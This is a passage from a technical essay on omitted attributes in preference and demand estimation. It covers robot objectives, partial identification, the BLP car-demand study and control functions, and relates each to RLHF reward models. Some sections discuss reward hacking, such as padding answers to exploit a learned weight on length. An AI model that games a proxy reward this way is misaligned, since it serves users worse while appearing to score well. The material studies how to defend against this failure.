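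If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This outcome may be tolerable, depending on the floors. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at or above u. Then, for any u and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough.

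The proof considers the feasible states with utility of at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest value of the objective. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources, which can be spent on an attribute in the objective. The resulting state is feasible and scores higher, so its utility must be below u. A robot that keeps pushing the objective towards its maximum will eventually score higher than every state with utility of at least u, and from then on, utility is below u.

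Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete objective can be pushed to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. If V = x + h, as in world 1, and the constraint is x + h ≤ 10, a robot could exchange tone for length forever at a constant utility of 10. Diminishing returns rule this out, because the hundredth unit of length is then worth less than the tone given up for it. Under some further conditions, it is enough that the ratio of each attribute's marginal utility to its marginal cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

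How much the theorem implies for chatbots depends on whether its assumptions hold. It describes optimisation carried to its limit, while RLHF stops early or applies a penalty. It also requires that attributes compete and can fall low enough to cause real damage. In the recommendation example, utility can't fall below 14.1 if no attribute can be negative. But the result doesn't depend on any error in the learned weights, so better estimates of w would not avoid it.

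One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If the objective equals the person's utility with those attributes held at their starting values, every gain in the objective is then a gain in utility. They acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard. Learning the objective from ratings adds another difficulty. The remedy requires the weight on length with the omitted attributes held fixed, which is 1 in world 1 and −1 in world 2, and the ratings don't reveal which. A learner that used the slope of 1 in world 2 would recommend increasing length, which would lower the person's utility.

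### Bounds on the weight

Even without new kinds of data, an analyst can report which weights are compatible with the ratings. Econometricians call this partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes starting with the values that the data alone allow, then adding assumptions one at a time to show how much each narrows the range. Sensitivity analysis instead starts with a model that gives a single answer, then relaxes its more doubtful assumptions to find the range of answers that results. Both methods show how much of a conclusion comes from the data.

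In the example, repeated ratings show that w + δ = 1 and var(Δη) = 3. Suppose again that length differences have variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between length and the omitted value ξ. Then δ = ρ√3/√(1 − ρ²). Since w = 1 − δ, a bound on |ρ| gives a range for the weight w.

| Largest correlation allowed, in either direction | Range of possible weights on length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 to 1.54 |
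| 0.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.76 | −1 to 3 |
| 0.9 | −2.58 to 4.58 |

The conclusion that raters like length holds for any correlation below 0.5. In World 2 the correlation is 0.76, which is above that threshold. If raters had judged each pair only once, var(Δη) would also be unknown, and the analyst would have to assume a bound on it too.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) also have to choose a limit in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, where they use past records to decide who should receive job training. Motivated workers may be more likely to enrol and to earn well afterwards, but the records don't include motivation. The researchers use a marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far unrecorded factors can change someone's odds of enrolling. If half the workers with a certain record enrolled, the odds are 1. A limit of Λ = 2 then allows an individual's true odds to lie between 1/2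 and 2, or a probability between 33% and 67%. Setting Λ = 1 assumes no unrecorded confounding.

To choose Λ, Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and see how much the estimated odds change. They then assume that the unrecorded factors matter about as much. Similarly, for a reward model, one could drop each represented attribute in turn and measure how much the weight on length changes, after correcting for rescaling. This bases the limit on data, but the assumption may be wrong, because an attribute that was hard to record could matter more than all those that were easy to record.

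### Choosing for the worst case

A developer who knows only a range for the weight can choose the policy whose worst outcome within that range is best. Suppose the developer can pad answers with up to 100 words. If the weight is between 0.46 and 1.54, padding helps even in the worst case, so under this rule the developer should add all 100. If it is between −1 and 3, padding might do harm, so the developer should add none. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from what the best choice would have achieved. For the range from −1 to 3, the developer would then add 75 words, which limits the regret to 0.75. The choice between the rules depends on how the developer weighs a missed gain against a loss.

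In Jin and colleagues' applications, worst-case reasoning changed the recommendations considerably. A method that ignored confounding recommended job training for nearly everyone. As the limit on confounding rose, the robust policy became more selective and favoured people with more education but lower past earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the method that ignored confounding would have enrolled no children, while the robust policy prioritised children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

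Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst case to the reward function itself. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and they train a policy to do well under the least favourable one. Let m be the amount by which a policy raises the proxy, in standard deviations. The true reward then rises by at least

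r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

also in standard deviations. Here χ² measures how far the policy's distribution of behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the policy does things that the base policy rarely does.

Length in the example has r = 0.5, which the analyst can work out from repeated ratings. Suppose the new policy favours longer answers among those the base model already writes, so that length rises by half a standard deviation and longer answers still cover more. Then χ² is 0.28 and utility rises by at least 0.09 standard deviations. If length rises by a full standard deviation, this lower bound falls to −0.23, so it no longer rules out a loss. The lower bound is highest when length rises by about 0.4 standard deviations.

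The guarantee is worse for padding, because long answers with little coverage are rarer in the base model's output than long answers with a lot. If padding raises length by half a standard deviation, χ² is 0.79 and the guarantee is −0.39. In world 2, padding would actually lower utility by 0.25. If coverage also goes along with length in world 1, where raters don't care about coverage, the guarantee is the same, but padding would actually raise utility by 0.25. The worst-case rule avoids padding in both worlds, so it prevents the loss in world 2 but gives up the gain in world 1.

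In experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. However, they found no principled way to choose r, so they searched over several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a simulation of insulin treatment. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces. For any other behaviour, the correlation imposes no constraint, and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low.

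To make the method less cautious, Liu and colleagues tried a version restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It did best when the evaluation used the same features. When the true reward included features absent during training, its advantage shrank, while the unrestricted version lost little. Assuming that the feature list is complete narrows the bounds, but it also rules out the omitted attributes that the bounds were needed to account for.

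### When the bounds are too wide

The main objection to these methods is that valid bounds often support no action. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), bounds on a policy's value estimated from records of past decisions are typically vacuous without a limit on confounding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude, more extremely, that if a robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off at once. They get a more useful result by assuming that the robot lowers omitted attributes only to raise others. A person can then achieve steady gains by regularly updating the objective to contain the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough.

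The bounds widen over a sequence of decisions because confounding can enter at each step. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) therefore consider cases where confounding affects mainly one decision, and test the approach on simulated treatment of sepsis and autism.

More data of the same kind would not narrow these bounds, but other kinds of data can. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine data sets that contain instruments or measurable stand-ins for the unrecorded factor. Under their assumptions, this identifies the value of each policy. They still choose policies pessimistically, but only to allow for estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow.

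Jin and colleagues suggest that when the bounds are too wide to decide who should get job training, it may be better to let people choose, because they know things about themselves that the records omit. A chatbot could similarly offer a short answer and a long one and let the user choose. The user can see how much each answer covers, even if the reward model can't represent it.

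## Car buyers and the quality the data did not record

An economist forecasting car sales under a new tax needs a single value, rather than a wide range, for the weight buyers put on price. Sales records alone don't provide that value, because price varies with qualities that nobody recorded. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, showed how to estimate the weight using outside variables and some assumptions about how carmakers behave. Economists call this approach BLP, after their initials. Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang (2026), in *Demand estimation without outside good shares*, still describe it as the workhorse of demand estimation.

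The data cover essentially every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, apart from exotic ones such as Ferraris. Each model in each year is one observation, for a total of 2,217. For each observation, Berry and colleagues had the car's sales, list price and four other attributes: horsepower relative to weight, size, miles per dollar of petrol, and whether air conditioning was standard. They did not know who bought which car. Buyers also care about style, prestige, reputation and their own past experience, as well as measurable features missing from the data. The average value buyers place on all of these is the car's ξ.

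### Why price rises with unrecorded quality

Economists' data may not record how solid a car's doors feel, but the carmaker knows. Borusyak, Caceres Bravo and Hull (2025), in *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments*, give two reasons why a more popular product tends to cost more. It probably has higher quality, which makes it more expensive to produce, and the firm may also charge a higher markup, the gap between price and production cost, because people want it. Price is therefore an endogenous attribute, meaning it is in the data but correlated with an omitted attribute. A regression that ignores this will understate how much buyers dislike high prices, because the expensive cars are also better in ways the regression omits.

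### From market shares to a linear equation

Write the average utility of car j as

V_j = w·x_j − αp_j + ξ_j

where x_j lists the recorded attributes other than price, p_j is the price in thousands of 1983 dollars, and α is how much each extra $1,000 lowers utility. V_j is an item constant, a single number for the total average utility of one product. Each household adds its own taste noise and picks the best option. One option is to buy no new car at all, which economists call the outside option. The analyst sets its average utility to zero, because the level is arbitrary.

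With many options, the logit gives these shares of households that buy car j and that buy nothing:

s_j = exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ exp(V_k)) and s_0 = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(V_k))

Both sums run over all the cars. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the denominators and leaves s_j/s_0 = exp(V_j). Taking logarithms gives

ln s_j − ln s_0 = w·x_j − αp_j + ξ_j

The left side contains only market shares, which the analyst has. The right side is a linear regression with ξ as its error term. Steven Berry published this step, known as the inversion, in 1994. It removes attenuation but not the correlation between ξ and price.

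Suppose 90% of households buy no new car, 6% buy car A and 4% buy car B. The item constants are ln(0.06/0.90) = −2.71 for A and ln(0.04/0.90) = −3.11 for B. The two cars have the same recorded attributes, except that A costs $12,000 and B costs $10,000. An analyst who ignored ξ would conclude that raising the price by $2,000 raises utility by 0.41. If each extra $1,000 actually lowers utility by 0.25, then A's unrecorded quality must be worth 0.41 + 0.50 = 0.91 more than B's.

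The inversion needs accurate shares. Berry and colleagues' shares came from the choices of roughly 100 million households, so sampling error was negligible. A survey of individual buyers would have been too small, since the largest public one recorded only about 500 new-car purchases a year, for more than 100 models. The shares also show that ξ can't be zero for every car. If it were, the real shares would differ from the model's predictions only through sampling error, and the differences in such data are much too large for that.

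The inversion also needs the share of the outside option, which depends on who counts as a potential buyer. Berry and colleagues counted every household. If only half of all households ever consider a new car, the car shares in the example double and the outside share falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Every item constant then rises by ln(2 × 0.90/0.80) = 0.81. In the plain logit, a separate constant for each year would absorb this shift. In the full BLP model, where attribute weights vary across buyers, Bugni and colleagues show that an unknown outside share generally leaves the parameters only partially identified, though useful conclusions are still possible when the uncertainty about the share is small. They cite a survey of 29 BLP studies in leading economics journals, 24 of which relied on ad hoc assumptions about market size.

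### What an instrument has to do

To separate α from ξ, the analyst needs price differences that have nothing to do with quality. An instrument is a variable z that supplies them. It must be relevant, meaning that it is correlated with price, and valid, meaning that it is uncorrelated with ξ. If price is the only attribute in the equation, then

cov(z, V) / cov(z, p) = −α + cov(z, ξ) / cov(z, p)

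The last term is zero for a valid instrument, so the ratio on the left equals −α. Suppose a rise in the yen makes Japanese cars $400 more expensive relative to other cars, and their item constants fall by 0.1. If nothing else about the cars or their buyers changed, each $1,000 increase in price lowers utility by 0.25. If the instrument is weak, meaning that z barely moves price, cov(z, p) is close to zero and even a slight correlation between z and ξ produces a large error.

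When there are other recorded attributes, the analyst can use two-stage least squares: first predict each car's price from the instruments and those attributes, then regress the item constants on the predicted price and the attributes. Berry and colleagues used a related but more general method, the generalized method of moments, which chooses the weights that bring the correlations between the instruments and the estimated ξ as close to zero as possible.

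### Rival cars as instruments

Berry and colleagues built their instruments from the attributes of other cars. In their model, the utility of owning a car depends only on that car, so a competitor's horsepower doesn't enter V_j. But it does affect the price, because a firm whose car has close substitutes has to keep its markup low or lose buyers. If a car has five similar rivals one year and none the next, it will probably cost more in the second year, although its quality hasn't changed.

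A car's price also depends on who makes its substitutes. If a Buick becomes more expensive and some of its buyers switch to an Oldsmobile, General Motors still gets their money, so it has less reason to hold the Buick's price down. Berry and colleagues therefore used three instruments for each attribute: the car's own value, the sum over the same firm's other cars, and the sum over rival firms' cars. They did the same for the constant term, for which the sums count cars, giving 15 instruments for the demand equation.

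These instruments are an awkward fit for the plain logit. They are relevant only because real carmakers pay attention to how similar cars are, which the plain logit ignores. Its estimates therefore imply almost the same markup for every car, from $4,630 for a BMW to $4,805 for a Chevrolet Cavalier. The full BLP model, with its varying weights, accounts for similarity.

### What the instruments changed

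The table compares ordinary least squares, which ignores the link between price and ξ, with the instrumented estimates. Both use the plain logit.

| | Ordinary least squares | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Price (per $1,000) | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Horsepower/weight | −0.121 | 1.965 |
| Air conditioning standard | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Miles per dollar | 0.263 | 0.052 |
| Size | 2.341 | 2.355 |
| Observations with inelastic demand | 1,494 | 22 |

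Demand is inelastic when a 1% rise in price lowers sales by less than 1%. A profit-maximising firm would not set a price at which demand is inelastic, because it could raise the price, take in more revenue and build fewer cars. In the plain logit, a 1% price rise changes sales by −αp(1 − s) percent, or about −αp when each car's share is tiny. Demand is therefore inelastic for every car priced below about 1/α thousand dollars. That threshold is $11,200 under least squares, which covers two-thirds of the observations, and $4,600 with instruments, which covers little more than the Yugo and similar cars. This is good reason to reject the least-squares estimate, but it doesn't establish that the instrumented estimate of −0.216 is correct.

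The weights on power and air conditioning changed even more than the weight on price, although the method treats both attributes as unrelated to ξ. Suppose least squares makes the coefficient on price too high by b, which here is 0.216 − 0.089 = 0.127, and cars with one more unit of some attribute cost π thousand dollars more, other recorded attributes being equal. The weight on that attribute is then too low by b·π, which compensates for the understated disadvantage of the higher price. Air conditioning was standard mainly on luxury cars. Berry and colleagues regressed log price on recorded attributes and found that cars with air conditioning had prices nearly twice as high, other recorded attributes being equal. If the premium was $10,000, the weight on air conditioning would be too low by 1.27. The weight actually changed by 1.32.

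The same explanation fits the other two attributes. Size was only weakly related to price once the other attributes were held fixed, and its weight hardly changed. Fuel-efficient cars were cheaper, so least squares had overestimated the weight on efficiency.

One endogenous attribute can bias the weights of attributes unrelated to the omitted quality. The same would happen in a reward model. Suppose longer answers tend to be more correct, the model omits correctness, and politeness is unrelated to correctness, but polite answers are 40 words longer on average. If the model's weight on length is too high by 0.5 per hundred words, its weight on politeness will be too low by 0.2. A developer who examined only politeness would find no omitted attribute that explains the error.

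In the least-squares regression, price and the recorded attributes explained 39% of the variance in the item constants. Berry and colleagues attribute the remaining 61% to unobserved characteristics, ξ. Their share could be larger, since any part of ξ that is correlated with price counts as explained. But the 61% also includes any error from assuming a plain logit and linear utility.

### The assumption about the other attributes

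All these results assume that a car's ξ is unrelated to the recorded attributes, other than price, of that car and its rivals. If that is false, the instruments fail too, because they consist of those attributes. Berry and colleagues called this a strong assumption but a natural starting place. They acknowledged that if firms choose recorded and unrecorded attributes together, it will hold only under very specific conditions.

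Borusyak and colleagues point out that the choice of features in a data set is often arbitrary, so there is no reason for the recorded ones to be uncorrelated with the rest. A firm that puts a powerful engine in a car may well give it better seats too. A car's ξ can also be correlated with its rivals' attributes. If carmakers learn that buyers in some market have come to like small, efficient cars, all of them will move in that direction, partly in ways the data record and partly in ways the data don't. Each car's ξ will then be correlated with the size of competing cars.

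Petrin, Ponder and Seo (2022), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Demand Models*, replace this assumption with one about how firms design cars. A carmaker chooses all the attributes, including the unrecorded ones, to maximise expected profit, and sets prices later. In hindsight it may have provided too much or too little of an attribute, but these mistakes should average zero and be unpredictable from what the firm knew when it designed the car.

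To use this idea, Petrin and colleagues start with a guess at the parameters. The inversion gives each car's ξ, which they treat as one more attribute that the firm chose. They infer production costs from observed prices by assuming that firms price for profit. They then calculate how much profit would have changed if a car had been slightly bigger or more powerful, or had a slightly higher ξ. They adjust the guess until these hypothetical gains and losses are as close as possible to uncorrelated with the firm's information.

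They applied the method to the 1995 car data, using the full model with varying weights. The average price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% price rise, went from −4.1 under the original assumption to −7.8 or −8.5, depending on the instruments. The average markup fell from $4,052 to about $2,300. The average weight on miles per dollar went from slightly negative to clearly positive. Recorded attributes explained 62% of the variation in the new estimates of ξ, the unrecorded quality. Under the original assumption, they would explain none. Powerful, large and air-conditioned cars had more unrecorded quality, and fuel-efficient cars had less, which could be why buyers had seemed indifferent to efficiency.

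Both models match the market shares exactly, but they also differ in how they explain why some 90% of households buy no new car in a given year. Under the original assumption, most people would rather not have a new car even if price didn't matter, whereas in Petrin and colleagues' version they want one but are put off by the price.

This is strong evidence that the original assumption affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the new answer is right. The estimates of ξ come from a model that assumes profitable design, and nobody has true elasticities to check the results against. The researchers also have to rule out a useless solution to the conditions, in which buyers are infinitely sensitive to price and attributes cost nothing to produce. The method recovered the true values well in simulations, but the simulated firms behaved exactly as the method assumes.

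### Recent work on the method

The exogeneity assumption is still common. *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026) replaces the logit formula with a much more flexible form of demand, but it still assumes that recorded attributes are uncorrelated with ξ and calls this assumption standard.

There is a theoretical reason the assumption has been hard to give up. In 2014, Berry and Haile studied what market-level data can identify when the analyst does not assume a formula for demand. With J products, the inversion becomes an unknown function of J shares and J prices, all of which depend on ξ, so they concluded that the analyst generally needs 2J instruments. Cost changes can supply J of them by shifting prices. The other J must shift the shares while prices stay fixed, and exogenous product attributes are the natural candidates.

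Borusyak and colleagues avoid the assumption by relying only on shocks to costs, such as changes in exchange rates, taxes or the price of materials. The shocks must arrive after firms have settled their designs but before they set prices, and must not affect what buyers want. Such a shock is a natural instrument for price, but estimating which cars buyers switch to also requires instruments, and those usually draw on attributes. One common choice, the number of cars in the same class, is invalid if firms introduce more models in the classes that buyers like best.

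Their alternative is to subtract the average cost shock in a car's class from the car's own shock. If costs rose by $300 for one small car and by $200 for small cars on average, the instrument is $100. When the shocks are random, this difference averages zero however many small cars there are, so it can't be correlated with the popularity of the class. For more complicated formulas, the analyst shuffles the shocks among comparable cars many times, recalculates the instrument each time, and subtracts the average of these results from the actual value. This is called recentering. In simulations where firms chose strategically which products to launch, instruments made from attributes gave substantially biased estimates, while recentered ones remained accurate.

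To get this robustness, an economist gives up learning the weights on the recorded attributes. Borusyak and colleagues note that many questions don't require those weights. To study a merger, for example, an economist needs to know how buyers respond to prices while the cars stay the same.

*Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (Borusyak, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result without the logit formula. An endogenous attribute can help if it strongly predicts a car's overall appeal, because it then serves as a proxy for the unobserved part of that appeal. Combined with good instruments for price, and under a technical condition on how much the data vary, it identifies the effect of any price change on a given set of cars. The effect of changing the endogenous attributes remains unidentified, because demand models that put overall appeal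 on different scales can predict the same effect for every price change but different effects for more horsepower.

Good instruments may also fail to give a unique answer. Jin and Xie (2026), in *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model*, construct a two-product example in which the usual estimation method has a second, false solution, even with unlimited data and theoretically optimal instruments. This happens because the inversion is nonlinear in the model with varying weights. The plain logit gives a linear equation, so enough independent instruments rule out a second solution.

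### Inverting ratings

The inversion itself works for ratings of chatbot answers. For each prompt, raters compare every answer with one fixed reference answer, which takes the place of the outside option. If raters prefer an answer in a share s of these comparisons, its item constant is ln(s/(1 − s)). The reference differs between prompts, but a separate constant for each prompt can absorb the difference. Without a common reference, putting the answers on one scale would require raters to judge overlapping pairs, such as A with B and B with C.

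Estimating an item constant precisely takes many comparisons. Its standard error is about 1/√(n·s(1 − s)), where n is the number of comparisons and s is the share the answer wins. For an answer that wins 73% of the time, the standard error is 0.71 with 10 comparisons and 0.16 with 200. The constants of very good and very bad answers are harder to estimate. An answer with a true win rate of 95% has a 60% chance of winning all of its first 10 comparisons, which would make its estimated constant infinite. With a single comparison per answer, as in the usual reward-modelling data set, the estimate is always plus or minus infinity.

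A developer could instead concentrate 100,000 comparisons on 500 answers, with 200 comparisons each, but would then have far fewer answers from which to learn how attributes matter. Public leaderboards collect many votes per chatbot, but the resulting constant describes a whole system, not an answer. For data with few choices per item, economists can use a control function, an extra regressor that absorbs the part of ξ correlated with price.

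Even perfect constants cover only the answers that people have rated, and a chatbot's answers start to change as soon as training begins. Berry and colleagues faced a similar problem in other work, when they used their estimates to predict how the petrol price rise of 1973 would affect the average fuel efficiency of new cars sold. The predictions for 1974 and 1975 were almost exact, because the cars on offer had hardly changed. From 1976, firms introduced new small, efficient models, and the predictions got steadily worse.

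### Looking for instruments in answers

Rival-product instruments work because firms watch their competitors when they set prices. A chatbot doesn't shorten an answer because a competing answer is similar, so the attributes of other answers don't affect its length. They could if companies adjust their chatbots' style in response to competing systems. But those companies would be responding to the same users, and a change in taste could affect the unrecorded qualities of all their answers at once, just as it could with small cars.

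The exogeneity assumption is even harder to defend for answers than for cars. A carmaker can change the seats and leave the engine alone. A language model produces an answer's facts, length, tone and formatting together, word by word, and a difficult question can affect all of them. If the data record tone but not correctness, we have little reason to expect the two to be unrelated.

Petrin and colleagues' solution doesn't obviously transfer either. A carmaker's design choices are informative because its profit depends on everything buyers value, including what the data omit. Training a chatbot on a reward model optimizes its answers for the learned reward, so they reflect the weights the developer has already estimated, including any errors. The approach might work for answers written by people whose pay depends on ratings.

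Cost shocks are a better model to copy, mainly because they change a car's price after its design is settled. A random word limit imposed before the chatbot writes would not work the same way, because the chatbot would also leave out content and so change ξ. Editing a finished answer could work if the edit altered the word count and nothing else that raters value. Borusyak, Chen and colleagues note that their result applies to any attribute with such a source of outside variation, not only to price. Random edits to length could therefore reveal the effect of length even if tone and formatting remained correlated with correctness. Identifying the weights on tone and formatting would require separate experiments.

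## Television subscribers and the unexplained part of price

Most preference data contain only one or two choices per item, too few to estimate item constants well. *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) describes a correction that works without these constants. It gets information about a product's omitted quality from its price instead of its market share.

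The application uses a 2001 survey of how American households received television. The sample has 11,810 households in 172 local markets, each with one cable company. Every household had four options: an antenna, cable with basic or extended service (the data don't separate the two), cable with premium channels such as HBO, or a satellite dish. The basic package averaged $28 a month and ranged from $16 to $45 across markets. An antenna was free and satellite cost the same everywhere, so households' response to price could be estimated only from differences in cable prices.

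The data include the number of channels and whether pay-per-view was available, but not the quality of the programmes. Programme quality is therefore part of ξ and makes price endogenous, as unrecorded quality did for cars.

### Households that seemed to like high prices

Petrin and Train first fitted a logit-type model with no correction, letting the weight on price differ between five income groups. The weight was −0.020 per dollar of monthly price for the poorest group, −0.005 for the next, and positive for the other three, which make up 56% of households. Taken literally, these weights mean that most households would rather pay more for the same television. The model also implied that extra cable channels made a package less attractive.

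Errors in the price weight distort anything calculated from it. Dividing the weight on pay-per-view by the size of the price weight should give the amount a household would pay for the option. Without the correction, this amount is $21 a month for the poorest group and $81 for the next, and the result is meaningless for the rest. With the correction, the amounts range from about $6 to $9.

### Two steps

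The first step is an ordinary regression that predicts the price of each cable package:

p = γ·z + μ

Here z contains the recorded attributes and an instrument. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same operator charged in its other markets as the instrument. Operators such as AT&T and Time Warner ran cable systems in many markets, and those systems shared some costs. The residual, μ, is the part of the price that z does not explain.

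In the second step, the residual enters the choice model as one more attribute:

U = w·x − αp + λμ + noise

The term λμ is the control function. Suppose channels and costs predict a price of $28 in two towns, but one company charges $28 and the other $34. The extra $6 may reflect better programmes. In Petrin and Train's estimates for the basic package, α is 0.100 for the poorest households and λ is 0.083. A $6 price increase due to higher costs therefore lowers the package's utility by 0.60. If the extra $6 has no recorded reason, utility falls by only 0.10, because the quality that tends to come with an unexplained price offsets most of the loss.

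### Why the residual removes the correlation

Split the omitted value into a part that follows the residual and a remainder that does not:

ξ = λμ + ξ̃

If the instrument is valid, ξ̃ is unrelated to z, and by construction it is unrelated to μ. Price is γ·z plus μ, so ξ̃, the noise that remains once λμ is in the model, is also unrelated to price. Among packages with the same residual, prices differ only because of z, and those differences don't indicate the quality of the programmes.

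The instrument is essential because without it the residual would be an exact combination of price and the recorded attributes, and no amount of data could separate the residual's weight from theirs.

*Control Function and Related Methods* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007) explains that this procedure gives exactly the same estimates as two-stage least squares when the outcome is a number and price enters linearly. When the outcome is a choice, the procedure needs stronger assumptions. For a probit, the instrument has to be independent of both μ and ξ, not just uncorrelated with them. An instrument that changed how widely ξ varies but not its average would be uncorrelated with ξ but not independent of it.

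The control function doesn't remove attenuation, because the remainder ξ̃ stays in the noise and shrinks the weights unless the analyst models it separately. Petrin and Train added a random term for it to each cable option, but neither term's estimated size was distinguishable from zero.

### What the correction changed

The sample had enough households per market to estimate market shares, so Petrin and Train could also apply the item-constant method from the car study.

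| | No correction | Control function | Item constants with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, poorest group | −0.020 | −0.100 | −0.092 |
| Price, richest group | 0.011 | −0.069 | −0.057 |
| Each extra cable channel | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Pay-per-view available | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With either correction, every group is estimated to dislike higher prices, and extra channels have a positive estimated value. The two corrections also imply similar price elasticities. If the basic and extended package becomes 1% more expensive, its share falls by 1.08% with the control function and by 0.97% with the item constants. For premium cable, the figures are 1.83% and 2.04%.

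*Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2003), an earlier version of the study, shows why the two methods agree. Regressing item constants on price with an instrument is algebraically the same as adding the price residual to that regression. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they treat ξ̃, which the item constants capture and the control function leaves in the noise. The paper also mentions that other researchers had found similar agreement for margarine and DVD players.

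This agreement is good evidence that the simpler method can replace the harder one, but it does little to confirm the value of −0.100, because both methods used the same households and instruments, and invalid instruments would bias both estimates. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.047, ten times that of the uncorrected weight, and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Petrin and Train argue that the uncorrected model's precision was false, since it came from assuming that price was unrelated to quality.

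### Prices in other markets

Economists dispute the instrument, which is valid if an operator's prices move together across markets because of shared costs but not if the cause is shared quality. Suppose a small operator buys better sports coverage for all its towns and raises prices in all of them. Its prices in other towns then predict the quality of its programmes in any one town, and the corrected estimates still count some of the appeal of quality as tolerance of high prices. Petrin and Train included separate constants for each of the seven largest operators, which would absorb a company-wide difference of this kind, but none for smaller operators.

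In *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Nevo (2001) used the same kind of instrument for breakfast cereals and listed ways it could fail. If scientists discovered that fibre reduces the risk of cancer, demand for high-fibre cereals would rise in every city at once. A regional advertising campaign would likewise raise demand across the cities in its region. Nevo therefore compared the results with those from a different set of instruments, based on stand-ins for local distribution costs such as supermarket wages.

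Petrin and Train made a similar check, using the average demographics of each market as instruments instead of the prices in other markets. Two households with the same income may face different prices because one lives in a richer town, and this difference can serve as an instrument if it is unrelated to unrecorded quality. The estimated response to price became stronger, as one would expect if the original instrument had picked up some shared demand. But a company might well offer better programmes in richer towns, which would make the new instrument related to unrecorded quality too.

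### Using the residual as a test

If price is unrelated to any omitted attribute that matters, the residual should have no weight in the choice model. Kim and Petrin (2013), in *Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models*, turned this into a formal test, in which a weight clearly different from zero is evidence of endogeneity. They tried it on simulated data from 200 markets, each with 20 households that either bought a single product or did not. The true price coefficient had size 1. The table gives averages over 500 simulations.

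| Production costs | Correlation of price with omitted attribute | Price coefficient, uncorrected | Price coefficient, corrected | Test detects endogeneity (1% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rising with the omitted attribute | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Linear, unaffected by it | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 99% |
| Exponential, rising with it | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 99.6% |
| Exponential, unaffected by it | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 85% |
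| Linear, no omitted attribute | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.2% |

The test produced few false positives or false negatives. It worked even when the correction did not fully succeed, because a residual only has to be related to the omitted attribute to reveal it.

The television result is less clear-cut than the published description suggests. Petrin and Train call the weights on the two residuals significant, but the weights are 0.083 (standard error 0.048) and 0.093 (standard error 0.050), both just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Those standard errors allow for estimation error in the first step. Imbens and Wooldridge point out that a test of whether a weight is zero doesn't need this allowance, because if the true weight is zero, small errors in the residual make no difference. Kim and Petrin found, in a nearly identical model of the same data, that the allowance raised the standard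 errors by 50% to 100%, so both weights would be significant at the 5% level without it.

With a single instrument, the residual is a combination of price, the recorded attributes and the instrument, so adding the residual to the model is equivalent to adding the instrument. The test therefore checks whether the instrument predicts choices once price and the recorded attributes are held fixed. A positive result could mean that price is endogenous, but it could also mean that the instrument is invalid and affects choices directly. The test also cannot detect omitted attributes that are unrelated to price.

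### When the residual doesn't simply add on

The method's first step assumes that price is a predictable part plus a residual. This is right if firms charge their costs plus a fixed markup and unrecorded quality adds a fixed amount to costs. But a monopolist's markup depends on demand, which depends on both recorded and unrecorded attributes. Quality might then add $2 to the price in one town and $8 in another, and no single residual captures it. In the simulation where the first step had the wrong form because costs were exponential and rose with the omitted attribute, the correction removed only about half of the bias.

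Petrin and Train acknowledge the difficulty and cite a result by Villas-Boas that, if price always rises with cost, some cost function and some distribution of the unobserved factors would make the control function correct even under monopoly pricing. This shows that the assumption can hold but gives no reason to think it does for cable companies. *Control functions and simultaneous equations methods* is more critical. It argues that non-additive models are typical when people differ in unobserved ways, that the method then requires a strong extra restriction, and that using it without that restriction produces biases.

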